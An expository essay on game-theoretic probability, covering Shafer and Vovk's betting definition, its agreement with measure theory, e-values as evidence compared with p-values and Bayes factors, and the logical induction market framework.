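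The proof assumes no distribution for the weather. In the measure-theoretic version, as Shafer and Vovk describe it, one postulates a complete probability distribution for all the variables and concludes that the averages converge except on a set of measure zero. Dawid's calibration theorem has this form, so we learn nothing useful from it about a program with a bad prior. In the betting version, Skeptic wins money by betting against such a program.

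### From the game to the world

By the theorem, either the averages converge or Skeptic grows rich. Anyone who wants to predict the weather from it must also assume that Skeptic will not grow rich. Users of measure theory make a similar assumption, *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. According to this principle, an event of very small probability singled out in advance will not happen.

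In Shafer's betting form of Cournot's principle, the more capital Skeptic ends with, the more his successful bets discredit Forecaster, provided that Skeptic started with one unit and never risked more. Cournot's original principle is the special case of a single bet. If Skeptic stakes his one unit on an event to which Forecaster gave probability 0.01, and the event happens, he ends with 100 units.

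Philosophers often object to Cournot's principle on the grounds that some improbable event always happens. For example, any exact sequence of wet and dry days over a year had a tiny probability beforehand. Defenders reply that the principle covers only events singled out in advance. Shafer points out that the betting form needs less emphasis on this condition, because a bet is by definition made in advance.

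Betting results can still be reported misleadingly. If ten people each bet one unit against the program, and one ends with 20 while the others lose everything, Shafer requires them to report 20/10 = 2. He also counts only the money Skeptic has when Skeptic stops betting. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, had suggested using the highest capital reached. Ville's inequality supports this as a significance test, because it limits the chance of ever reaching a given level, but the highest capital can include money Skeptic later lost.

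Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests interpreting Skeptic's capital on a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for comparing hypotheses. On this scale, capital between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence against Forecaster, and capital above 100 is decisive. If the outcomes follow the probabilities that Forecaster announces, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

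The hypothesis that Skeptic will not grow rich is an unproved assumption. Shafer and Vovk state it as the claim that no strategy can both guarantee that Skeptic avoids bankruptcy and give him a "reasonable chance" of becoming rich, and they concede that "reasonable chance" is undefined. A critic could fairly say that the phrase brings back the notion of probability that the game was supposed to explain. Measure theory also needs an unproved assumption to connect its probabilities to real events such as the weather, so the objection doesn't favour either definition.

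It does set both apart from an approach that relies on coherence alone. Vovk includes coherence in the game but argues that it doesn't connect forecasts to reality by itself. The program whose only models give rain a 20% or 40% chance is coherent, yet Skeptic can get rich betting against it where it rains on 70% of days.

Forecasts that survive many such attempts gain some authority. Vovk calls probabilities *impersonal* when they come from a published rule, such as the one in genetics that predicts a child's colour blindness from the parents' status and the child's sex. If people have seriously tried to make money by betting against a clearly stated rule and failed, he thinks its probabilities come close to being objective. He would not extend this to a person's forecasts, since their quality can drop suddenly. By the same reasoning, a rain-forecasting program that its makers keep revising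 would earn less trust from its record than one they leave unchanged.

### Judging only the forecasts that Forecaster issued

Dawid's prequential principle restricts a test to the forecasts that Forecaster issued and the outcomes that followed. Suppose two programs both give rain a probability of 0.3 on the first day and, if that day is wet, 2/3 on the second. If the first day is dry, program A would forecast 1/7 for the second day and program B would forecast 1/2. Before the first day, A therefore gives second-day rain a probability of 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.3, and B gives it 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55. If the first day is wet, the two programs have identical records. A test that compared the second day's weather with 0.3 for A and 0.55 for B would treat them differently because of their dry-day forecasts, which neither program issued.

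Dawid and Vovk show that an ordinary significance level can break the principle in the same way. A significance level is the probability, under the program's full distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and it usually depends on the forecasts the program would have made if earlier outcomes had been different. But many useful tests behave nearly the same under every distribution that could have produced the forecasts. For example, the average error tends to zero with probability one under all of them. Dawid and Vovk call the requirement that a test behave this way the *strong* prequential principle.

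The betting game satisfies both versions automatically, because it contains only forecasts, bets and outcomes. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle vague, "a meta-principle more than a principle", but adds that in game-theoretic approaches "you can't avoid it".

The principle suits human forecasters, who usually can't say what they would have forecast in other weather. The case for it is weaker for an artificial agent, because engineers can run the program on invented weather and read its forecasts. Programs A and B may behave very differently after the next dry day even though their records so far are the same. Engineers who chose between them by their records alone would ignore this information. To learn which of the two forecasts is better, however, they need real dry days and a Skeptic who bets on them, because the outcomes in invented weather are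 made up.

### When Forecaster prices only some bets

Forecaster need not have an opinion about everything. Dawid and Vovk consider a temperature forecaster who gives only an expected value, or an expected value and a variance, or an interval that will contain the temperature with odds of at least 99 to 1. If the forecast is an interval, Skeptic may buy a ticket for 0.01 that pays 1 if the temperature falls outside it, but he may not sell one at that price.

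With fewer bets on offer, many payoffs no longer have an exact price, though some still do. Shafer and Vovk give the example of a share that costs 8 dollars today and will cost either 5 or 10 tomorrow. A contract pays 100 dollars if the price rises and nothing otherwise. An investor with 60 dollars can reproduce this contract by borrowing another 100 and buying 20 shares. If the price rises, the investor gains 40 dollars and has 100. If it falls, the investor loses 60 and has nothing. The contract is therefore worth exactly 60 dollars.

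Now suppose the share price may also stay at 8. Buying 20 shares still covers the contract, and no cheaper strategy does, so the upper price remains 60. The lower price falls to 0, because someone who pays even one dollar for the contract will lose that dollar if the share price does not move, and trading in the shares can't make up the loss.

The same range comes from a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. The market's offer is consistent with every distribution under which tomorrow's expected share price is 8. One of these makes it certain that the price will stay at 8, so the contract's expected value is 0. Another assigns probability 0.6 to a rise and 0.4 to a fall, so the expected value is 60. All the others give values in between.

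In general, the credal set contains every distribution under which none of the available bets has a positive expected gain. *Duality* is the claim that a payoff's upper price equals its highest expected value over this set. Half of the claim is easy to prove. Under any distribution in the set, Skeptic's expected final capital is at most his starting stake. If his final capital always covers the payoff, the stake must therefore be at least the payoff's expected value. This holds for every distribution in the set, so the upper price is never below the highest expected value. The harder half is to show that Skeptic never needs a larger stake than that.

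*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) uses such ranges to connect Shafer and Vovk's theory with the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability. This leads to trees in which each step from one situation to the next has its own imprecise model. The two-day example, with its promise that the second forecast will lie between 0.5 and 0.8, is a small tree of this kind.

Quantum physics gives odds that no single distribution over all the quantities involved can reproduce. Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026), in *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, consider two distant scientists who each measure a particle with one of two settings and get +1 or −1. For each of the four pairs of settings, quantum theory gives ordinary probabilities for the two results. If the results of all four measurements, two per scientist, had one joint distribution, a certain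 combination of their correlations could not exceed 2, but under the quantum odds it is 2√2, about 2.83.

A betting game can use these odds unchanged, because the scientists bet only on the measurements they make. Nomura and colleagues let Nature fix the results of all four measurements in advance, and they give the scientists two kinds of bet. One kind makes money if the results depart from the quantum frequencies, and the other makes money if the fixed results depend systematically on the scientists' choice of settings. Nature cannot defeat both, so the capital from at least one kind grows without limit. The example shows that the game handles partial offers naturally. It does not show that measure theory fails, because measure theory can describe the same experiment with a separate distribution for each pair of settings.

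### Where the two definitions agree

For most problems that people have studied, betting and measure theory are not rivals in a strong sense, because they give the same probabilities.

In the simplest case, Forecaster follows a known rule, so one probability measure P describes all the forecasts. Skeptic can then turn any standard test of P into a bet. If the test rejects P when some event A happens, he spends his one unit on 1/P(A) tickets that each pay 1 if A happens. When A is two wet days, P(A) = 0.2, so he buys five tickets. After a wet first day each ticket is worth 2/3 and his capital is 3.33, and after a second wet day his capital is 5. He can reproduce this capital by betting on one day at a time. Ville's theorem extends the idea to events that depend on infinitely many days. Conversely, any bet is also a valid test, because by Ville's inequality Skeptic's capital reaches C with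 probability at most 1/C under P.

A Forecaster who follows no known rule is harder to analyze. In *Prequential probability*, Vovk (2009) compares two numbers for an event that depends on both forecasts and outcomes, such as an average error above 0.1 over a thousand days. The first is the event's upper probability in the betting game. The second is the highest probability the event could have under any rule Forecaster might be following, if that rule gives the true probabilities for the weather. He proves that, when outcomes are yes-or-no, the two numbers are equal for all Borel sets, a class that includes practically every event anyone would want to test.

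Vovk interprets this result as showing that the Bayesian and prequential viewpoints are equivalent. Rejecting a series of forecasts in the betting game means rejecting every Bayesian who could have issued them. The theorem also weakens Shafer and Vovk's objection that nobody has written down a distribution behind a weather forecaster's announcements, because a measure theorist who considers all the possible distributions at once gets the same number. Vovk's rules use only past outcomes, whereas a meteorologist also looks at temperatures and winds, but Vovk notes that the proof still works if Reality sends one of finitely many signals before each forecast.

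Similar results hold when each step has only upper and lower prices. For processes with finitely many states, *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) reports that the game's upper price is never below the measure-theoretic one, and that the two are equal when the prices at each step are exact. *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) extends this agreement to imprecise prices. The agreement holds for every Borel-measurable payoff that is bounded below, and for every limit of an increasing or decreasing sequence of payoffs that each depend on finitely many steps.

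*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) explains why the definitions agree so often. It describes a game between Gambler, who chooses a betting strategy, and World, whose score is the expected value of a payoff minus Gambler's winnings. If World moves first, it announces a probability distribution. Gambler will exploit any distribution that allows a profitable bet, so World must choose one that doesn't, and its best score is the highest expected value of the payoff in the credal set. If Gambler moves first, World can pick the worst outcome for the chosen strategy, and the best Gambler can do is hold World's score to the game-theoretic upper price. The two definitions agree exactly when neither player gains by moving second, a condition game theorists call *minimax duality*.

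Pascal's and Fermat's answers to the problem of points correspond to the two sides of such a contest. For a prize of 100 dollars, Frongillo shows that Pascal's method gives Gambler's best strategy, which is to start with 25 dollars, bet it all on the player who is behind, and bet the resulting 50 on the same player if that player wins. Fermat's method gives World's best distribution, a probability of 1/4 for each way the two remaining matches can go.

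Frongillo proves duality for games with finitely many rounds, even when each round has infinitely many possible outcomes. Earlier theorems by Shafer and Vovk allow infinitely many rounds but require either finitely many outcomes per round or a single distribution in place of a credal set. Frongillo calls his paper a work in progress and conjectures that duality extends to infinitely many rounds. Without that extension, his general theorem does not cover the law of large numbers, although the game-theoretic and measure-theoretic versions of that law each have their own proof.

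Duality also restricts which sets of distributions a betting game can represent. In the earlier example, the building site is either in a wet place, where the chance of rain is 50% every day, or in a dry one, where it is 10%. The probability of a wet day followed by a dry one is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the wet place and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the dry place. Suppose Skeptic may make only daily bets that have no expected gain in either place. He must pay 0.5 for a rain ticket and 0.9 for a dry-day ticket, so a bet on the sequence costs him 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That would be the probability of the sequence if the site moved from the wet place to the dry place overnight. Frongillo's duality requires a credal set that allows such switches. If a tester is sure that the site doesn't move, the daily prices don't reflect that information.

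### What is left of the difference

Mathematically, the betting definition is more like a second description of probability than a rival theory. The remaining differences are in what each definition provides besides a number for each event.

One advantage of the betting definition is that it supplies a strategy. Many events have probability zero in measure theory, and that number alone doesn't distinguish between them. In the betting game, each of these events has its own strategy that makes money if the event happens, so a proof can also serve as a program for testing forecasts. Frongillo shows that strategies can differ even when the distribution does not. Suppose two matches remain in a level contest and the players will split the 100 dollars if it ends in a tie. Fermat's four probabilities are still 1/4 each, but Gambler must now start with 50 dollars and bet 25 on each match. However,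 a proof offers this advantage only if it constructs the strategy, and Frongillo's own theorem shows that strategies exist without constructing them.

Game-theoretic results also hold for every sequence of outcomes, which matters when Reality responds to the forecasts. Suppose a program publishes the probability of a traffic jam on a road. Drivers stay away when the forecast is at least 50% and otherwise crowd onto the road. A measure theorist can describe the drivers' behaviour, but the forecasts are then not the true conditional probabilities, so a theorem that assumes they are does not apply. The betting strategy still works. If the program forecasts 30% every day and the road jams every day, a Skeptic can start with 1 unit and each day buy 0.2 tickets per unit of capital, each costing 0.3 and paying 1 if the road jams. His capital is then multiplied by 1.14 daily and reaches about 50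 units after thirty days.

Supporters have sometimes overstated the advantage of partial offers. Frongillo, who favours the game-theoretic approach, considers it unfair to claim that measure theory must specify the expected value of every quantity. The measure-theoretic law of large numbers for martingales, for instance, assumes only that each new term has an expected value of zero given the past. He thinks it is fairer to criticise such theorems for leaving their credal set implicit, whereas a betting protocol lists exactly which bets are available. The protocol also avoids conditions on which sets and functions are measurable, at least when events come one at a time.

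One mathematical difference concerns Kolmogorov's sixth axiom, which covers infinite collections of events. Frongillo finds that duality always holds for a broad class of betting games if the distributions need not satisfy this axiom, but can fail if they must. In its most general form, then, the betting theory matches a version of measure theory weaker than Kolmogorov's. This difference never affects an agent that forecasts finitely many outcomes over a finite period.

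Neither definition determines which probabilities an agent should announce. A program that forecasts 50% every night plays a valid game. If rain falls on 30% of days, Skeptic's strategy will make money from these forecasts, but the definition of probability gives the program no method for finding the 30%. A Bayesian prior is one such method, and Vovk and colleagues derive another from Skeptic's strategies.

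## The case for e-values as a measure of evidence

Skeptic's capital can also measure evidence, a use that doesn't depend on how mathematicians define probability. To test a hypothesis, a scientist can bet against it and report the factor by which the bet multiplied the money at risk. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) recommended this as a replacement for the *p-value*, the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. He considers p-values too complicated for a wide audience. In his view, a scientist who multiplies the money at risk by 5 may deserve attention, and one who multiplies it by 100 may have settled the matter.

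Statisticians now call such results e-values. Supporters argue that e-values limit how often a true hypothesis looks false, as p-values do, but are easier to combine and don't require the prior that a Bayesian comparison needs.

### E-values and e-processes

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, but Skeptic suspects heads has a 60% chance. Before each toss, he spends 60% of his capital on heads tickets and 40% on tails tickets, which cost 0.50 each. Heads multiplies his capital by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If he starts with 1 unit and 60 of 100 tosses land heads, he ends with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 units.

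This figure is an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the tested hypothesis. If the coin is fair, one toss turns 1 unit into an average of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Every later toss also leaves the average unchanged, so Skeptic's expected capital after 100 tosses is still 1.

When the hypothesis is a single distribution P, every e-value S with expected value exactly 1 is a likelihood ratio. The products S(y)P(y) over all outcomes y are non-negative and add to 1, so they form another distribution Q, and S = Q/P. Shafer calls Q the *implied alternative*, but Skeptic doesn't have to believe it. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, give the example of file compression. If a program such as zip shortens a record of 1,000 tosses by 10 bits, the e-value against a fair coin is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The record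 clearly contains a pattern, but nobody would conclude that the coin follows the distribution implied by zip.

An *e-process* is a sequence whose value when one stops is an e-value, no matter when that is, as long as the decision to stop uses only data already seen. Skeptic's capital after each toss is an e-process, because no rule for quitting can make a fair game favourable.

A sequence of separate e-values may lack this property. Suppose a tester bets 1 unit on heads in the first toss and a new unit on heads in the second. Each bet pays 2 or nothing, so each result is an e-value. The tester stops and reports the first result if that bet wins, and otherwise reports the second. For a fair coin, the reported figure has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so it is not an e-value. After losing the first unit, the tester added a second without counting it, which breaks Shafer's rule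 against risking more than the starting unit.

### Why a true hypothesis rarely looks bad

Ville's inequality has a short proof. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and Skeptic stops betting as soon as he has at least 1/α units. Consider his capital after N tosses. Its expected value is at most 1, since stopping early gives him no advantage. Let r be the chance that he has stopped by then. With probability r he has at least 1/α, and otherwise he has at least 0, so

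1 ≥ r × (1/α), and therefore r ≤ α.

This is true for every N, so the chance that his capital ever reaches 1/α is also at most α. If the coin is fair, Skeptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long he plays. The same proof works for any e-process, because the definition of an e-process limits its expected value at the moment of stopping.

### How much to bet

Bets on heads and tails partly cancel out, so spending 60% of the capital on heads tickets and 40% on tails tickets has the same effect as staking 20% on heads at even odds and keeping the rest. The following table compares this with other stakes when the true chance of heads is 60%.

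| Share of capital staked on heads | Expected capital after one toss | Expected change in log capital per toss | Capital after 60 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.0150 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.0201 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 1.08 | −0.0024 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.20 | −∞ | 0 |

Staking everything gives the highest expected capital, 6.2 after ten tosses, but by then Skeptic has a 99.4% chance of having lost all his money. In 1956 John Kelly explained that a bettor who reinvests should maximise the expected logarithm of capital instead, because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". Capital is a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, that sum grows at close to its average rate, which is highest for the 20% stake. In general, if Q is the true distribution, the likelihood ratio Q/P has a higher expected logarithm than any other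 bet against P. Statisticians call this bet *log-optimal*.

The growth rate also indicates how much data Skeptic will need. At 0.0201 per toss, he reaches 20 units after about ln 20/0.0201 = 149 tosses. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (Orabona, 2026) reports that the expected waiting time approaches this formula as the permitted error α shrinks. For a study of fixed size, Shafer recommends publishing an *implied target*, the capital that corresponds to the expected log growth under the implied alternative. For 100 tosses, the target is 7.5. If it were 1.1, readers could tell before any data were collected that the study would be a waste of time.

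Skeptic often has no particular alternative in mind. He can divide his starting capital among many bettors, each of whom assumes a different chance of heads. If he spreads it evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, he has only 0.9 units after 60 heads in 100 tosses. After 70 heads he has 427, almost as much as the 432 he would have made by betting on 60%. After 80 heads he has 23 million, compared with 25,000 from the 60% bet. The weights look like a Bayesian prior, but *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) points out that they need not express any belief. They only divide the money, and Ville's inequality holds whichever weights he starts with.

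The division still affects how soon Skeptic succeeds. Suppose heads has a 51% chance. A Skeptic who knew this would need about 15,000 tosses to reach 20 units. Orabona's formula gives about 5,800 more for a Skeptic who doesn't know the chance but puts enough of his money on very small bets. The formula is exact only as α approaches zero. When the coin is nearly fair, an even spread can take many times longer than the formula gives, and the ratio has no upper limit.

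### Hypotheses that allow many distributions

The composite hypothesis "heads has at most a 50% chance" allows many distributions. Skeptic can play a separate game against each one, using the same tosses. In the game against a chance of p, heads multiplies his capital by 0.6/p and tails multiplies it by 0.4/(1 − p). After 60 heads in 100 tosses, he has 3,325 units in the game against 40% and 7.5 units in the game against 50%. He reports his lowest capital across all the games, which is 7.5 units. For the broader hypothesis "at most 55%", the lowest is only 1.7 units.

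The minimum is an e-value because it never exceeds the capital in the game against the true distribution, and that capital has an expected value of at most 1. In the published discussion of Shafer's paper, Peter Grünwald showed that every e-value for a composite hypothesis can be obtained this way.

Bayesians usually compare hypotheses with a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, each averaged over a prior. Grünwald pointed out that Bayes factors against composite hypotheses are often not e-values. Suppose the tested hypothesis allows a 40% or a 50% chance of heads, with equal prior weight, and the alternative is 60%. One toss gives a Bayes factor of 0.6/0.45 = 1.33 for heads and 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 for tails. If the coin is fair, the expected value is 1.03, so a bettor with these payoffs would profit on average even though the tested hypothesis is true.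 The expected value is 1 only when averaged over the prior. Putting all the weight on 50% restores the factors 1.2 and 0.8, which have an expected value of 1 for the fair coin and 0.96 for the 40% coin. Grünwald and his co-authors showed how to find such priors more generally.

For some very broad hypotheses, Skeptic cannot make money in any single game that is fair under every distribution in the hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of testing whether data are exchangeable. Skeptic can still test such a hypothesis by playing many games at once and reporting the lowest capital among them. The reported figure is an e-process, even though it does not follow the capital of any single game over time.

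Skeptic can also test a claim about an average without describing the distribution at all. Suppose a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that its mean is μ. Before each observation X, Skeptic chooses a number λ between −1/(1 − μ) and 1/μ, and the observation multiplies his capital by

1 + λ(X − μ).

The limits on λ keep Skeptic's capital from falling below 0. If the mean is μ, X − μ has an expected value of 0, so the factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the shape of the distribution. The coin bet is the special case μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, where X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With the same μ and λ, observations of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 multiply Skeptic's capital by 1.08, 1.16 and 0.96, which leaves him with about 1.2 units. A Bayesian test of the same claim requires a prior over all distributions with that mean, an infinite-dimensional set. Chugg and colleagues consider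 this possible but less direct, and the answer depends heavily on the prior.

### Estimates from values not yet refuted

The same parallel games can estimate an unknown chance of heads. Skeptic plays against every possible value, and a statistician keeps the values against which Skeptic has less than 20 units. If Skeptic spreads his capital evenly as before, 60 heads in 100 tosses leave the values from 0.44 to 0.75. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is 0.545 to 0.654. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the statistician ever discards the true value is at most 5%. Statisticians call the resulting series of sets a *confidence sequence*.

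The usual 95% confidence interval after 60 heads in 100 tosses, from 0.50 to 0.70, is narrower than the betting set, but its guarantee holds only if the number of tosses was chosen in advance. Shafer calls his version of the betting set a *warranty*, meaning that either it contains the true value or Skeptic has multiplied his money by 20.

Shafer's own example is a series of measurements whose errors average zero and never exceed 1 in size. After a hundred measurements, a suitable strategy warrants that the true quantity is within 0.272 of their average. Shafer extends this to a distance of 2.72/√n after any number n of measurements, but the guarantee can't hold for every n at once. If a fair coin decides whether each error is +1 or −1, the average error is certain to exceed that distance at some point in an endless series. A guarantee for every n at once would then give Skeptic a sure way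 to reach 20 units, which is impossible in a fair game. Guarantees that hold at all times require slightly wider sets.

### Combining results

Suppose a second team hears about the 60 heads and, because the result looks promising, tosses the coin another 50 times. It gets 30 heads and an e-value of 2.7. The product of the two e-values is 20.5, which is what Skeptic would have if he had carried his 7.5 units into the second experiment. The product is a valid e-value even though the second team might not have tossed the coin at all after a less promising first result.

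P-values don't combine this easily. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, which encourages a manager to pay for 30 more. Standard methods for combining p-values don't work here, because they assume that the second batch would have been tested whatever the first had shown. Recalculating one p-value from all 80 patients fails for the same reason.

Multiplying e-values requires each new bet to be fair given everything already seen. If three analysts each place the 60% bet on the same toss, the product is 1.2³ = 1.73 for heads and 0.8³ = 0.51 for tails. For a fair coin, the product's expected value is 1.12, above the limit of 1 for an e-value, because the analysts have counted one toss three times. The average of e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on one another, because averaging is equivalent to dividing one unit equally among the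 bets.

E-values also deal with the case of a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds one effect at the 5% level. If each test was a bet of 1 unit that paid 20 for a significant result, the scientist lost 19 bets and won one. The average score is then 1, which is no evidence of an effect. Shafer adds that this conclusion may be unfair if the first 19 experiments looked promising. If the scientist had staked only part of the money on each bet, 20 successive scores slightly above 1 could have multiplied to a substantial figure.

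### E-values against the alternatives

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 criteria that statisticians and philosophers have proposed for a measure of evidence, and compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors. Fifteen criteria, such as whether the measure stays the same when someone converts metres to feet, concern a fixed set of data. The other six concern studies that continue, stop early or might have gone differently. The table shows some criteria on which the measures differ. In the table, likelihood ratios compare two single distributions, Bayes factors use a prior that expresses the analyst's beliefs, and the last column lists what holds for every e-value or e-process.

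| Criterion | P-values | Likelihood ratios | Bayes factors | All e-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits errors when the hypothesis is true | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combines dependent results | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Combines studies when earlier results determine whether to run more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
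| Ends up favouring the true hypothesis as data grow | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully met, out of 21 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

Chugg and colleagues conclude that e-values meet the most criteria of any measure that can handle composite hypotheses, but by a plain count Bayes factors meet more, 14 to 12. Six of those 14 are for ways of continuing or combining studies in which Bayes factors generally provide no limit on errors. If those six don't count for Bayes factors, they meet only 8, and e-values rank first. The ranking therefore depends on whether one wants limits on errors, which many Bayesians don't consider part of evidence. Chugg and colleagues also warn against treating the list as a scorecard.

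Well-chosen e-values do better than the last column suggests. For example, a bet that always returns exactly the stake is an e-value that never favours any hypothesis, but many e-values designed for specific problems eventually expose a false one. For each of the 21 criteria, at least one e-value or e-process meets it fully or in part, though none meets them all.

### Objections and replies

Dawid, who opened the discussion of Shafer's paper, liked the proposal but worried that a tester with no definite alternative has "an embarrassment of riches". The same 60 heads can produce very different e-values. The bet on 60% gives 7.5, while Shafer's favourite rule for converting a p-value p into an e-value, 1/√p − 1, gives 4.9 from the p-value of 0.028. *There are natural scores* (Greenland, 2021) calls that rule "most unnatural" and prefers the logarithm of 1/p. With natural logarithms this is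 also an e-value, here 3.6. With logarithms to base 2 it is 5.1 bits, which makes the result about as surprising as five heads in a row.

Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values also depend on the choice of test, and Bayes factors on the prior. They concede that statisticians agree less about what makes a good e-value than about what makes a good p-value. Log-optimality selects one bet when there is a definite alternative, but without one, two honest testers may report different amounts of evidence from the same data. A tester who publishes the bet in advance at least can't choose the most favorable one after seeing the data.

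Greenland also asks what a large score means when the background assumptions are doubtful. Suppose somebody forgot to record some of the tails. Skeptic would make money against a fair coin, and nobody could tell from the score alone whether the coin was biased or the record was incomplete. The bounded-mean bet reduces this problem because it assumes less about the data, but careless recording would distort its score too.

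A small e-value does not support the hypothesis. If only 30 of 100 tosses land heads, the coin is almost certainly unfair, yet a Skeptic who bet on 60% heads has 0.00004 units left because he bet on the wrong side. Shafer thinks the lesson of a losing bet may simply be to try a different one next time. After 50 heads, the same bet leaves him with 0.13 units, and the data favour a fair coin over a 60% coin by nearly 8 to 1. That conclusion is legitimate because 60% was a serious alternative and the e-value was a likelihood ratio. The result doesn't show that the coin is fair, since a 51% coin would explain the data almost as well.

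Statisticians who base all evidence on likelihood have a different complaint. Under their *likelihood principle*, two sets of data count equally as evidence if the probabilities that the competing hypotheses give them are proportional. Suppose a coin is tossed twelve times and lands heads nine times and tails three times, with the third tail on the last toss. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.073 if the experimenter planned twelve tosses, but the same tosses give 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Skeptic's toss-by-toss bet on 60% heads gives 2.6 units under either plan. But other e-values depend on the plan. A bettor who staked everything on at least nine heads in twelve tosses would have 13.7 units, and one who staked everything on the third tail taking at least twelve tosses would have 30.6.

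E-values therefore only partly satisfy the principle. Chugg and colleagues show that for any distribution P in the hypothesis, an e-value is never larger than some likelihood ratio Q/P. They accept that this weaker connection may not be enough for strict believers in the principle.

Other critics doubted that betting would help scientists communicate. The statistician Christian Hennig wrote that the paper "fails at its core aim of enabling a better communication of statistical evidence". He argued that many people are uncomfortable with betting or bad at it, and that scientists shouldn't want a particular outcome to win. Harry Crane, another statistician, asked, "what is the point of a fictitious bet?" He wants researchers to lose something real when they are wrong. The philosopher Barbara Osimani didn't find betting scores easier to understand than Bayesian methods and so far saw no reason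 to prefer them. Participants in the online discussion called for experiments on whether people misread betting scores less often than p-values. Such experiments would help test Shafer's claim about communication, but Ville's inequality is a theorem and doesn't depend on their results.

The most practical objection to e-values is that they need more data. A conventional 5% test that looks once, after 100 tosses, rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if at least 59 land heads. Skeptic's toss-by-toss bet needs 63 heads to end with 20 units. If heads has a 60% chance, the conventional test succeeds 62% of the time and Skeptic succeeds 31% of the time, or roughly 40% if he may stop as soon as he has 20 units. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that protection against repeated looks may involve this kind of loss of power.

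Part of the loss comes from the choice of bet. Skeptic could stake everything on getting at least 59 heads, which would leave him with 22.6 units if he won and nothing if he lost. This bet is also an e-value, and it succeeds exactly as often as the conventional test. Shafer proves that some all-or-nothing bet is the right choice for a tester who wants only the best chance of reaching a given level in one experiment. The disadvantage is that a near miss leaves the tester with nothing to stake on further tosses. After 58 heads, a toss-by-toss bettor would still have 3.3 units.

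The conventional test can also reject a hypothesis that the data favour. Suppose the serious alternative to a fair coin is one with a 70% chance of heads. The test detects such a coin 99% of the time, and it rejects the fair coin after 59 heads in 100 tosses. But 59 heads are about three times as probable with a fair coin as with the alternative, and a Skeptic who bet on the alternative has lost two-thirds of his money.

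## The case for beliefs set by competing traders

So far, Skeptic has been outside the program, betting against its forecasts. A program could also run many bettors internally and announce odds at which none of them can grow rich. Researchers in agent foundations, which studies ideal reasoning for artificial agents, have made this idea into a standard of rationality. They hold that the beliefs of an agent with limited computing power should be prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

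The case for this standard starts from the Bayesian scheme's requirement that an agent know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose the rain program trusts a weather simulation that takes three days to run. The code and tonight's data determine what the simulation will predict for tomorrow, so the laws of probability require the program to be as sure of that prediction as it is of the code and the data. It can't be, because the simulation won't finish in time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

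Dutch book arguments lead to the same requirement, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell the agent a bet that is certain to lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that this requirement is implausibly strict. They keep the argument but allow only bookmakers whose strategies an efficient algorithm can produce.

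### Markets, traders and exploitation

Logical induction rests on four definitions:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, so its price is the agent's probability for the sentence.
- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of established sentences. For example, it might publish on day n every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
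- A *trader* produces a trading strategy every day. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices, and small changes in the prices may cause only small changes in the orders. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth has a floor but no ceiling. To find the possible values on a given day, one values its cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is still consistent with the published sentences.

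A market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth 1, so the trader is ahead by 5 that day and by 50 on day 100. The trader's net worth never falls below −4.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

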